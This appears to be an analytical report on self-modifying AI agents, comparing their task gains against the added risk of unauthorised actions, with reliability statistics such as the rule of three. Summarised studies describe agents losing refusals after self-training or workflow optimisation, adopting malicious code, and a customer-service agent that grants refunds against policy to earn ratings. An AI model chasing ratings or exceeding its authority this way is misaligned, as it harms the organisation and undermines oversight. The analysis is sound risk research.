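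Experience helped, but turning it into skills added nothing on average. Skills did somewhat better on tasks that required an exact answer, while a plain record of experience usually did better on open-ended ones. This is fairly good news for deployers, since keeping a plain record changes the agent much less than building a growing library of procedures.

A frozen agent might also have achieved part of the improvement. On healthcare questions with exact answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.321 when reset and 0.857 with either form of learning. A jump that large may mean the agent had learned what form of answer the evaluator required, although the scores alone can't establish this. If so, a member of staff could have told a frozen agent the same thing in one sentence.

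Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026), in *Holding a Steady Course*, got better results by strictly limiting what the agent may store. In their system, KEEL, an automatic test runs a series of checks on the finished task, and a model links each passed or failed check to something the agent did. Passed checks can support a skill, and failed checks can support a lesson. The system tracks each claim in a skill separately, and later tasks can confirm the claim, contradict it or lead the system to retire it.

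KEEL was tested on 166 tasks in 20 families of related work. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 44.0% to 65.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 59.6% to 65.7% and GPT-5.4's from 39.8% to 44.0%. On the first task in each family, before there was anything to learn from, KEEL had no advantage over a simpler learning method. It did better from the second task on, which suggests that the stored knowledge was responsible. Lessons from failure helped more than skills did. With Opus 4.6, lessons alone gave 63.9% and skills alone gave 59.0%.

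KEEL lowered the score of a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 37.3% to 28.9%, perhaps because the model misjudged the evidence when creating the knowledge or could not apply the result. A firm that runs a small model to save money could therefore pay extra for learning and get a less capable agent.

KEEL also depends on a test that shows, after every task, which checks failed. Zhong and colleagues give some reason to think that such outside information is essential. In one experiment with four rounds of revision, a model's accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply when it reviewed only its own attempts, but kept rising when a teacher guided it. However, that experiment covered only one model and one category of task. In their main comparison, which used all six models and fewer rounds, the teacher's guidance produced a lower average than self-revision (27.5% against 31.1%). Outside feedback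 probably matters, but the evidence that it beats self-review is weaker than Zhong and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

### Other gains, and what each was measured against

*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the skill most responsible for a failure and rewrites it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the system answered 38.7% of the test questions correctly, against 17.9% with skill rewriting switched off. On GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as web research, the figures were 66.0% and 52.3%, a difference of about nine questions in a test of only 65. The system never used most of its refined skills in the GAIA test, because no test question was similar enough to those it had trained on, so it is unclear where the nine extra correct answers came from.

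In *SKILLMASTER*, Yang, Piao and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself. They trained a small model both to do tasks and to manage its own skills, and rewarded a change to a skill according to whether it helped on four related tasks. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the model succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the next best method, in which an outside teacher writes the skills. A firm could do this training once and then freeze the result, so the score is little evidence of the value of letting an agent keep changing in use.

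The best-known older result is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own program, tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. It raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, from 20% to 50% without any change to the underlying language model. However, the starting version was deliberately simple. The right comparison is with the best open-source agents that people had designed by then, and the final version was roughly level with those, so the gain was close to zero. The experiment did show that an automatic process could catch up with a good deal of human engineering.

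Self-change can also make an agent cheaper to run. Huang and colleagues had an agent, SpeedRunner, store its skills as program code, which it can run without having to read and reason through written instructions every time. In a simulated grid world where the agent picks up objects and carries out instructions, SpeedRunner's success rate rose from about 67% to nearly 100%. By the end, it produced about an eighth as many tokens (the pieces of text that vendors charge for) as an agent that did not learn. The savings were smaller in the two other simulations.

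KEEL, by contrast, raised the average cost of a task with Opus 4.6 from $0.19 to $0.80. The extra $0.61 per task came with 21.7 more successes per hundred tasks, so each additional success cost about $2.80. That is good value if an employee would otherwise spend half an hour repairing the failed task, but poor value if a second attempt would usually have worked.

| Work | With learning | Compared with |
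|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 31.1% (best method on average) | 10.2% with no skills; 74.5% with human-written skills |
| Guan and colleagues | 0.582 | 0.469 when reset; 0.585 with a record of past work |
| Fan and colleagues | 65.7% (Opus 4.6) | 44.0% with no stored knowledge |
| Zhou and colleagues | 38.7% (Humanity's Last Exam) | 17.9% without skill rewriting |
| Yang and colleagues | 98.7% (ALFWorld) | 89.9% for another learning method |
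| Huang and colleagues | About an eighth of the tokens (grid world) | An agent that does not learn |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50% (SWE-bench) | 20% for its own first version |

Only Zhong and colleagues' row includes skills that people wrote for the same tasks, and those skills easily outperformed the agents' own. No row includes an agent that staff updated repeatedly during the work, which is the comparison a deployer needs.

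### Whether the gains compound

An agent's early lessons could make later ones easier to learn, so a small gain in the first month might become a large one by the third year. SpeedRunner shows a modest version of this, as its later programs call its earlier ones. In Crafter, a survival game, the longest chains of these calls averaged nearly nine programs, but SpeedRunner's average progress in the game stayed below 30%.

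There is better evidence that the gains level off. When Zhou and colleagues trained their system on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 54.5% over three rounds of revision, with each round adding less than the one before. They attribute this to large gaps in the early skill library, whereas most skills added later resemble existing ones. An invoice agent would presumably follow the same pattern, learning the quirks of its forty main suppliers in the spring and having little left to learn about them by autumn.

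A larger library is also harder to use. When Liu and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the right skills for each task and let it decide which to load, it passed 51.2% of the tasks. When they mixed in irrelevant skills, the pass rate fell to 43.5%, and the share of runs in which the agent loaded all the right skills fell from 49% to 31%. Guan and colleagues saw a related problem in GPT-4o, an older model, which accumulated more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often.

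According to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), memories that a model keeps rewriting become more useful at first, then less useful, and can eventually leave an agent performing worse than one with no memory. The underlying experiences were not at fault, because the same experiences produced quite different memories when the model updated them on a different schedule, and an agent that kept only the raw records remained competitive. In a stream of abstract puzzles, agents that could keep, delete or merge their records mostly kept them, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to merge.

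This could happen to the invoice agent. One note records that a supplier bills in euros, and another that its sister company bills in pounds. To save space, the agent merges them into "this group bills in euros". The next revision starts from the merged note, so the fact that the sister company bills in pounds is lost. Hermes Agent has to condense its notes like this fairly often because its memory files are small. Its skills have more room, so they are less at risk.

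An agent can adapt to new tasks and keep most of its skill at old ones. Huang and colleagues trained SpeedRunner on simulated electricity experiments, then switched it to classification tasks. At the switch, its performance fell to about that of an agent that had learned nothing, because its old skills were of little use on the new tasks. When retested on the old tasks after 200 episodes of the new ones, it had lost only 3.3 percentage points and had become 27% cheaper to run. Another method, which only adds skills, improved by 4.4 points on the old tasks but became 41% more expensive.

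That result also complicates the argument that agents gain from adapting when their tasks change. Rapid change gives an agent more to learn, but what it learns becomes outdated sooner. The gain should be largest where the work changes too fast for staff to keep up but slowly enough for the agent to use each lesson several times. None of these experiments followed an agent through months of real work, so the long-term gain remains mostly a guess.

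### What a new base model does to stored skills

Vendors release new language models every few months, and a better model may not need the old instructions. SkillsBench includes two successive versions of one model in the same agent program. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 22.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 passed 30.6%. With the curated skills, they passed 45.3% and 44.5%. The gain from the skills therefore fell from 23.3 percentage points to 13.9, because Opus 4.6 outperformed Opus 4.5 only when neither had skills.

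Fan and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. A firm that ran Opus 4.6 could have gained 21.7 points by adding KEEL, compared with 15.6 by switching to GPT-5.6 Sol without any learning. The comparison is rough because the two models come from different vendors and ran at different reasoning settings. Stronger models also don't always benefit less, since GPT-5.4 started lowest of the three and gained least.

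Which skills stay useful with a new model probably depends on what they contain. The new model may well be able to parse an awkward file format that the old one struggled with, which makes a skill written to work around the problem unnecessary. Keeping that skill may even do harm, since 16 of the 84 tasks in SkillsBench went worse with curated skills than without them. But no vendor's training data will include the fact that a particular supplier bills in euros or that the test server uses port 2222. Local knowledge of this kind is the part of the adaptability gain most likely to last, though it is also the part that staff could most easily write down, if they noticed it.

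Changes to the model itself are less durable than notes and scripts. If the firm replaces the model, the new one can read the existing files, but the firm would have to repeat any retraining.

### From task scores to business value

A higher success rate matters only if it leads to more or better finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether this happens with AI coding tools. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one stage in producing software that people want, so when it speeds up, work can pile up at the other stages.

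These numbers are for AI tools in general, so they can't be applied directly to agents that change themselves. But the same thing can easily happen to an invoice agent. If it learns to prepare invoices twice as fast and a manager still approves payments on Fridays, suppliers are paid no sooner. The gain from adapting has to be measured at the end of the process, in invoices correctly paid or staff hours saved.

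A firm can measure the gain from self-adaptation by dividing incoming invoices at random between a self-building agent and a frozen one that staff update as they normally would. The comparison needs to run for several months. If each agent handles 500 invoices a month and gets about 90% right, chance can easily produce a difference of 3 or 4 percentage points in a single month. Over six months, this margin of error shrinks to about 1.5 points, which is small enough to detect a gain of 3 points. The real margin is somewhat wider, because a single bad note can cause errors in many invoices at once.

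## How likely unauthorised actions are, and what self-change adds

A trial that divides invoices between a self-building agent and a frozen one can count unauthorised actions as well as correct payments. If the best frozen agent has probability p of doing something unauthorised during one task, and the self-building agent has probability p + d, then d is the added risk per task.

This is much harder to measure than the gain, because the events are rare. Suppose the frozen agent oversteps once in 10,000 invoices. If it handles 500 a month, it will average 0.3 unauthorised actions in six months, and the firm will most likely see none. Even if self-change triples the rate, the self-building agent will average fewer than one over the trial. A firm therefore has to rely on outside evidence. Safety tests and surveys give some idea of p, and laboratory experiments that test an agent before and after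 it changes itself give some idea of d.

### How often agents in general overstep

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. All 19 occurred in just 10 of the runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true share of runs with an unsanctioned action could plausibly be from 4% to 14%.

The testers had switched safeguards off, which is a reasonable way to find out what a model might do without restraints. But a firm's agent normally runs with safeguards on, and nobody can use the test results to estimate how often it would misbehave without knowing how much the safeguards prevent. Safety testers also tend to pick tasks that leave room for misbehaviour, and most invoices leave very little, so the tests are a poor guide to how an agent would behave when processing invoices.

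According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, Salt Labs, the research arm of the security company Salt Security, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals about agents in ordinary use. Of these, 49.8% had confirmed or suspected that an AI agent in their organisation took an action in the past year that wasn't intended, expected or authorised. More than half of that group reported an unauthorised transaction or call to an outside service, and more than four in ten said an agent had changed or deleted data.

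The question covers more than unauthorised actions, since it includes mistakes and surprises within an agent's authority. Suspicions may also be wrong. Salt sells protection against such incidents, so it benefits from a high number.

The number may also be too low. Only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace what an agent did from the first instruction to the outcome, and more than six in ten thought they would need hours or days to reconstruct one agent's work from the day before. Organisations that can't see what their agents do will miss some unauthorised actions. The survey also includes organisations without agents. ITPro puts the share with at least one agent at 86%, so if all the others answered no, the figure among organisations with agents is about 58%.

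Whatever the right correction, 49.8% is a share of organisations, not tasks. Of those organisations, 60% run more than ten agents, which may complete anywhere from a few hundred to several million tasks a year. The survey also doesn't separate agents that change themselves from agents that don't, so it can't be used to estimate d. Frozen agents can also surprise people. In the survey, 77% of respondents said their agents chain actions across other agents and tools in sequences that no single team designed.

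### Retrained models and reorganised workflows

Shao and colleagues studied d more directly in their experiments on misevolution. A test at launch won't find misevolution, because it develops later. And since the agent gathers its own experience, nobody screens what it learns from.

The researchers examined each of the four parts of an agent, in most cases by testing the agent's safety before and after the part changed. For changes to the model, they tested four of the self-training Absolute Zero models and a fifth model that had trained on planning tasks it generated. After training, all five were less safe when tested on standard collections of harmful requests and risky situations. When the researchers reran the training of two Absolute Zero models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps. The self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

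SEAgent, a system that learns to operate a computer by practising on its recent failures, changed more visibly. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

These results matter to a firm whose agent retrains its own model, which a product like Hermes Agent doesn't do. Changes to workflow are a more likely concern. Shao and colleagues used AFlow to improve a workflow for ordinary programming problems over 20 rounds, starting from a single step in which the model wrote an answer. They then gave both the original and improved workflows requests for malicious programs. The original refused 36.3% of them and the improved one refused 5.6%, while the share of requests that produced a harmful program rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

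Nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous, and a reviewer who read it line by line would probably have approved it. The model writes three answers independently, and a final step combines them or picks one. That step favoured detailed answers, so it chose, for example, a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages simulating the communication.

But a programmer might have built the same workflow by hand, since asking a model several times and choosing the best answer is a common technique. A frozen agent with that workflow would refuse just as rarely. The workflow therefore explains the fall in refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the fall counts towards d only if the firm's staff would have chosen a safer workflow. Like most measurements of the gain, a before-and-after test of safety leaves out what staff would have done otherwise.

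### Tools that agents write or adopt

To test tools, Shao and colleagues wrote 25 cases, each around a different type of security flaw. In one, the agent first gets a harmless request to unpack an archive into a folder, and may write a small tool to do it. It then gets a second archive, which might contain a file whose name directs it to a different folder. Unless the tool checks for such names, that file could overwrite the computer's list of user accounts.

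Across eight language models, the agent handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 56%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest, at 76%. The tool was flawed in slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check.

The 65.5% is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of the tools an agent writes are unsafe, because every case concerned a known type of flaw. There is also no "before" figure. A frozen agent that can run code would write a fresh script for each archive, and the same model would presumably often make the same mistake. What self-change adds is reuse. A discarded script exposes the firm once, whereas a saved tool exposes it every time the agent unpacks an archive, until someone fixes it. (A fix to a saved tool also lasts, which is a point in favour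 of keeping tools.)

A tool that is safe for its original purpose can also be unsafe for a later one. In another of their examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in each patient's age and postal code, which can be enough to identify someone.

The risk from adopted tools comes more clearly from self-change. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each project into a tool. The most cautious of six models refused 27 samples (7.28%), and GPT-4o refused one. A frozen agent never adopts a tool by itself, so a firm that lets its agent install code from public repositories takes on a new risk. The size of that risk depends on how often the agent encounters malicious code, which these tests can't measure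 because every sample was malicious. The agents also weren't prompted to look for danger in these tests, and they refused far more often when Shao and colleagues added such a prompt.

### Memory, and the agent that gave refunds

Shao and colleagues found the most striking result in SE-Agent, the coding agent that draws strategies from its past attempts. They ran it on a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba and had it work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then tested it on the requests for malicious programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them. The model was the same in both cases, and the only difference was text in the prompt about how to fix software.

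Refusals fell by 45 points, but the share of requests that led to a harmful program rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent neither refused nor successfully carried out another quarter of the requests. The fall in refusals therefore overstates the increase in harm, although a better model may succeed where this one failed.

Obeying requests for malware is quite different from what an invoice agent would do. Shao and colleagues tested more similar work, using 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a record of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In one, a medical agent had received good feedback for reassuring answers. When the next request came from a person who had been shot, the agent offered comfort and suggested deep breaths. Averaged over seven models, the agents followed the record against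 the interests of the user or the organisation in 71.8% of cases, and they never acted against those interests without the record.

The researchers wrote those records by hand, so the 71.8% measures how readily models follow a misleading history, not how often an agent would acquire one. To study that, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that started with an empty memory and handled 100 customers' requests in turn. They tested it on ten fixed queries every ten rounds.

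The agent was stable for the first fifty rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, a customer asked for an unreasonable refund. The agent granted it, received a high rating, and stored the episode. At round 60, its performance on the test queries collapsed because it had begun to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

Each step was sensible from the agent's side. It recorded what it did and how the customer responded, then looked up successful cases when a similar request arrived. Nothing in the record showed that the refund broke policy, because the rating came from the customer, who was pleased. In the update rule, the feedback r measured satisfaction but not whether the refund was permitted. The process could then reinforce itself, since more refunds bring more high ratings, which the agent stores as further evidence that refunds work.

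This example is also the closest either study comes to an unauthorised action, and a frozen agent with the same model would not have had the misleading episode to copy. But it is a weak basis for estimating how likely such actions are. There were only ten test queries, so one answer changes the result by ten percentage points, and a different sequence of customers might have produced the same collapse at round 20 or not at all.

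Something similar has reportedly happened in practice, which makes the simulation harder to dismiss as artificial. The Romanian news site Știrile ProTV, relaying a CNBC report, describes a customer-service agent that IBM found approving refunds against the rules. After receiving positive reviews for such decisions, the agent started to pursue reviews instead of following policy. The account doesn't give the number of refunds or explain how the agent learned, so it could have changed its memory, or its developers could have retrained it on the reviews.

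### A habit of acting

In the refund case, the agent learned from a bad episode. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether good episodes could also do damage. They let agents build up experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful tasks. The language models stayed fixed, but for each new task the program added the three most relevant pieces of experience to the prompt.

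On BrowserART, a test of harmful requests to an agent that uses a web browser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17% of the requests without experience and 23% with it. GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50%. If the test has about 100 requests, as the whole-number scores suggest, Claude carried out six more with experience, which could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the wider pattern, because Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of harmful tasks and the rate rose in all 21 comparisons. The average rise was about 12 percentage points on BrowserART, 8 on the household tasks and 3 on the other set of web tasks.

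In the cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, many of the notes described a general routine, such as opening something and placing an object inside it. Others described an action that is fine in most settings but dangerous in some, such as lighting a flame. These two kinds of note together accounted for 95% of GPT-4o's cases on BrowserART.

The explanation is that an agent given only harmless tasks never has a reason to decline, so its notes are full of steps that led to success and contain nothing about declining. When a harmful request arrives, the program retrieves the closest notes, which are all about how to get such things done. An invoice agent could end up with forty notes on how to pay suppliers and none on when to leave an invoice unpaid. When Zhao and colleagues had the program retrieve more notes per task, GPT-4o behaved less safely, as this explanation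 would predict.

The remaining cases have a less worrying cause. Sometimes the agent had been safe only because it got the required output format wrong, and the notes corrected that. This explained 38.9% of Claude's cases in the household. The agent had tried those tasks and failed, rather than declining them, and experience made it more competent. The gain in adaptability therefore extended to actions nobody wants.

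A longer prompt can also make a model behave worse, whatever the added text contains. To rule out length as the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra descriptive detail in the agent's general instructions, keeping the prompt the same length. For this comparison they used a system that kept adding to its memory as it worked, so the figures for the agent with experience differ slightly from those above.

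| Model and setting | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, browser | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, browser | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o, household | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |

The percentages are the share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out. Length alone had little effect, and in one case the agent with longer instructions was safer than the original, so the content of the experience must have caused most of the rise. A separate analysis of one Qwen model supports this. The stored experience strongly influenced the output through all of the model's layers, while the influence of the substitute text faded in the deeper ones.

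Experience can make an agent more or less willing to act, depending on whether it acted or refused before. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 50 harmful tasks along with the harmless ones and let them store their refusals. This kept down the number of harmful tasks that GPT-4o later carried out, but GPT-4o also completed fewer of the harmless ones. When the agents stored successful attempts at harmful tasks instead, they became steadily less safe.

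The timing of the deterioration varied between experiments. In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, safety fell early and never returned to its starting level, and it fell further in longer runs of more than 800 steps. The retrained Absolute Zero models deteriorated gradually, while the refund agent deteriorated suddenly after seeming fine. A firm can't assume that problems will develop slowly enough for someone to notice a trend.

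### From harmful requests to unauthorised actions

The two groups used different systems, mostly different models and different tests, yet both found that agents became less safe after learning from harmless work, so a coincidence is unlikely. It remains uncertain how well this finding applies to an agent that pays invoices.

Most of the tests measured whether an agent obeyed a harmful request or wrote unsafe code. An invoice agent rarely gets requests for malware. It more often gets a genuine invoice for £6,200 when its limit is £5,000, which doesn't look harmful. A habit of acting rather than refusing could well carry over to such invoices, because the agent has paid hundreds of them and its notes describe how. The spending limit may even erode more easily than the refusal to write malware, because the model's vendor trains it to refuse malware but doesn't know about the firm's £5,000 rule.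 The firm can, though, put the rule in every prompt and have the payment software enforce it. Neither study tested a limit of this kind, so the carry-over is only a reasonable guess.

It also matters how often the agent has a chance to overstep. The probability of an unauthorised action in a task is roughly

share of tasks that offer an opening × chance that the agent takes it

The experiments measure the second factor, because nearly every test task offered an opening. As an illustration, suppose an invoice agent takes 17% of its openings when frozen and 23% after changing itself, which are Claude's rates on BrowserART. If one invoice in 1,000 offers an opening, a firm with 6,000 invoices a year can expect about one unauthorised action a year from the frozen agent, and self-change adds roughly one more every three years. At a firm with the same agent and the same number of invoices, but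 where one invoice in 50 offers an opening, the frozen agent would take about 20 unauthorised actions a year and self-change would add about 7.

Self-change can also alter the first factor. An agent that can only look up orders has no opportunity to issue refunds, but once it writes itself a refund tool, every complaint is an opportunity to issue one.

The frozen agent used for comparison should again be one that staff keep up to date, and staff instructions are also mostly about how to get things done. The longer instructions in Zhao and colleagues' control contained descriptive detail, not procedures that people had written for similar tasks, so the control doesn't settle whether a good staff manual would have the same effect as the agent's own notes. If it would have the same effect, much of the measured rise is part of p and would occur without self-change. Researchers could test this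 fairly easily by giving one agent its own notes and another the same number of notes written by people, then sending both the same harmful requests.

Self-change might also lower the risk. Summer Yue's agent stored a rule about getting approval after it deleted her emails, and if a manager corrects an invoice agent for paying £6,200, the agent could store the limit more prominently. An agent that doesn't adapt can also do damage when circumstances change. Știrile ProTV mentions a drinks manufacturer whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels, treated them as an error and kept ordering more production, which was a costly mistake but not obviously an unauthorised action. The experiments with harmless tasks give self-change little opportunity to lower the risk, because the agents are never corrected for going too far.

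The results may also not hold for current models, because both groups worked mainly with models from 2024 and 2025 and vendors have released several generations since. More capable models were not reliably safer in these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models tested, but the hand-written records misled it most easily, and GPT-5 least easily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest starting rate and the smallest rise on BrowserART, but in the household its rise was larger than GPT-4o's. A firm therefore can't infer from these results whether a 2026 model would be safer or less safe.

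The evidence as a whole makes it more likely than not that d is above zero for an agent that stores its successes freely and gets its feedback from people who benefit when it bends the rules. It doesn't support any particular value of d. In Zhao and colleagues' first set of tests, the relative increase in harmful tasks carried out ranged from about 3% to almost 50%, and a firm could use that range to check whether its decision depends on the value of d.

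### From one task to a year

A small risk per task can be a large risk per year. If an agent has probability p of doing something unauthorised in one task, it has probability 1 − p of getting through that task without doing so. If tasks are independent, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one unauthorised action is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Most people would call a customer-service agent reliable if it overstepped once in 100,000 tasks. If it handles 200,000 tasks a year, the formula gives a 1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, chance of at least one unauthorised action in a year. The firm should expect an average of two a year.

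If self-change raised the rate by 35%, about the same as the relative rise for Claude on BrowserART, the rate would go from 1 in 100,000 to 1.35 in 100,000.

| Tasks a year | Average number, frozen | Average number, self-building | Chance of at least one, frozen | Chance of at least one, self-building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 9.5% | 12.6% |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 39.3% | 49.1% |
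| 200,000 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 13.5 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At a million tasks, the chance of at least one unauthorised action is practically the same for both agents, but the self-building agent commits three or four more of them a year on average. The average number is therefore the better figure for choosing between agents. The yearly probability is more useful for deciding whether to have a response plan ready.

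The formula can also be used to estimate the incident rate per task from the Salt Labs survey. If half of organisations have at least one incident a year and each runs 200,000 tasks, the rate is about one in 290,000 tasks. If each runs 10,000, the rate is about one in 14,500, so the same survey result could come from agents that differ in reliability by a factor of twenty.

For self-building agents, though, the assumption of independence is doubtful. A frozen agent's mistakes can also cluster, for instance when a supplier changes its invoice format, but a self-building agent carries its mistakes forward by design. After the refund agent stored its lesson, each similar request was likely to go wrong for the same reason. When the probability changes from task to task, the formula has to multiply a separate term for each one:

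1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Even this needs each probability to take account of what the agent has learned by then, which nobody knows in advance.

When unauthorised actions cluster, the probability of having any in a given year can be much lower than the simple formula suggests, but the bad years can be much worse. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of learning a bad lesson about refunds, which leads it to make 20 unauthorised refunds before someone notices. If it otherwise behaves perfectly, it averages two unauthorised actions a year across 200,000 tasks, the same as the frozen agent in the table, but the firm would see none in nine years out of ten.

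## What a good record proves once the agent has changed

A firm whose agent gets through its first year without an unauthorised action will naturally consider giving it more to do. Nakajima recommends roughly this, according to Foundation Capital's account of his talk. In that account, a developer starts a self-building agent on low-risk work such as web scraping (copying information from websites). As the agent "demonstrates reliability", the developer cautiously moves it on to harder work such as financial decisions, much as an organisation gives an intern more responsibility.

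### The argument for earned trust

The argument has three steps:

1. The agent did well on low-risk tasks.
2. Past conduct predicts future conduct.
3. So the organisation may widen the agent's authority.

A good record must justify some trust. Firms promote people because of their records, and anyone who gave records no weight would have little reason to trust any software either. In some respects, a record is better evidence about a frozen agent than about an intern. The agent is the same program on every task and never gets tired, and a firm that keeps good logs can check everything it did, whereas a manager sees only a fraction of an intern's work.

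The argument is stronger still if the organisation widens authority in small steps. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 series, which had made over 62 million flights, though flight tests before certification might amount to only about 1,000. No regulator could infer from 1,000 flights that millions more would go well. But at certification the regulator only needs confidence in the first six months of flying, by the few aircraft then in service. Those flights then join the record and support the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have since formalised this "bootstrapping" for self-driving cars.

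A firm could do the same with its invoice agent. After a few clean months on invoices under £500, the agent would move on to invoices under £1,000, and so on, with the spending caps and human oversight that Foundation Capital also recommends. The firm would never risk much more than the record supports. How well this works depends on how much a clean record proves, and on whether the record still applies to the agent when the firm raises its limit.

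### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has completed n tasks without an unauthorised action, and that each task independently carried the same probability p of one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, the record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that luck would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

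p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tasks the bound is about 1 in 333, and after 20,000 it is about 1 in 6,700. An invoice agent that handles 500 invoices a month would take two months to complete 1,000 tasks and more than three years to complete 20,000.

The bound is the highest rate that is reasonably plausible given the record, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. Even after 20,000 clean tasks, the bound is about 1 in 6,700. At that rate, an agent with 200,000 tasks a year would take about 30 unauthorised actions a year.

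The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every unauthorised action. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Missed actions are a real concern because few respondents to the Salt Labs survey could consistently trace their agents' work. A thousand near-identical invoices from the same ten suppliers are also weaker evidence than a thousand varied ones, because the tasks are not fully independent. Assessors can include doubt about independence in the calculation, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains.

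### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

To show that an agent oversteps less than once in 100,000 tasks, a firm needs a record of 300,000 tasks without an overstep. A firm whose agent handles 500 invoices a month would take 50 years to build that record. An agent that overstepped once in 100,000 tasks on average would have only a 5% chance of producing it, and one that overstepped once in a million would have about a 74% chance.

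Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the general case for software in aircraft, nuclear plants and similar settings. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t/(t + s)

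If s equals t, the probability is one half, so a program with 1,000 clean hours has only even odds of completing another 1,000. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To expect even odds of a billion clean hours from testing alone, the observer would have to watch the program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Many copies could run at the same time, but their combined hours would still have to reach a billion.

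Removing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the common ones appear first. In test data from a command-and-control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Littlewood and Strigini also mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running.

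Other writers later credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, which they denied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By then, cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the trustworthiness of the test set-up had become another limit on what testing could show. A firm could similarly run a frozen agent through 300,000 simulated invoices, but the firm would then have to show that the invoices resemble real ones and that the automatic checker recognises unauthorised payments.

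Most invoice agents don't need to be as reliable as an airliner. If a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough, the firm can show it with 3,000 clean invoices, which it can collect in six months. When the required reliability is this modest, earned trust is a sound policy for a frozen agent that keeps doing one kind of work.

### What a self-change does to the count

The rule of three uses one value of p for every task, which makes sense only if the same system did all the tasks under similar conditions. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), an unreviewed draft survey, makes the broader point that safety assurance normally assumes the system in use is the one that was evaluated.

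Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 clean tasks but last changed itself after task 950. The current version has completed only 50 of them, so its bound is about 6%, compared with 0.3% for all 1,000. If the agent changes itself every 20 tasks, no version completes more than 20, and the bound never falls below about 14%. Hermes Agent's background review could easily make changes more often than that.

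The longer record still bounds the agent's average rate of unauthorised actions across all its versions. When the probability of such an action varies from task to task, the chance of a clean record is at most (1 − p̄)ⁿ, where p̄ is the average probability over the n tasks. The rule of three therefore still holds for the average, and 1,000 clean tasks bound it at 0.3%.

The record covers every version of the agent so far, but the firm is about to give new authority only to the latest one. An agent could carry no risk for 990 tasks and then learn something that gave it a 20% chance of overstepping on each task. It would still have an 11% chance of completing the next ten cleanly and reaching 1,000 with a perfect record. Similarly, the simulated refund agent was stable for fifty rounds and then collapsed.

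### From web scraping to payments

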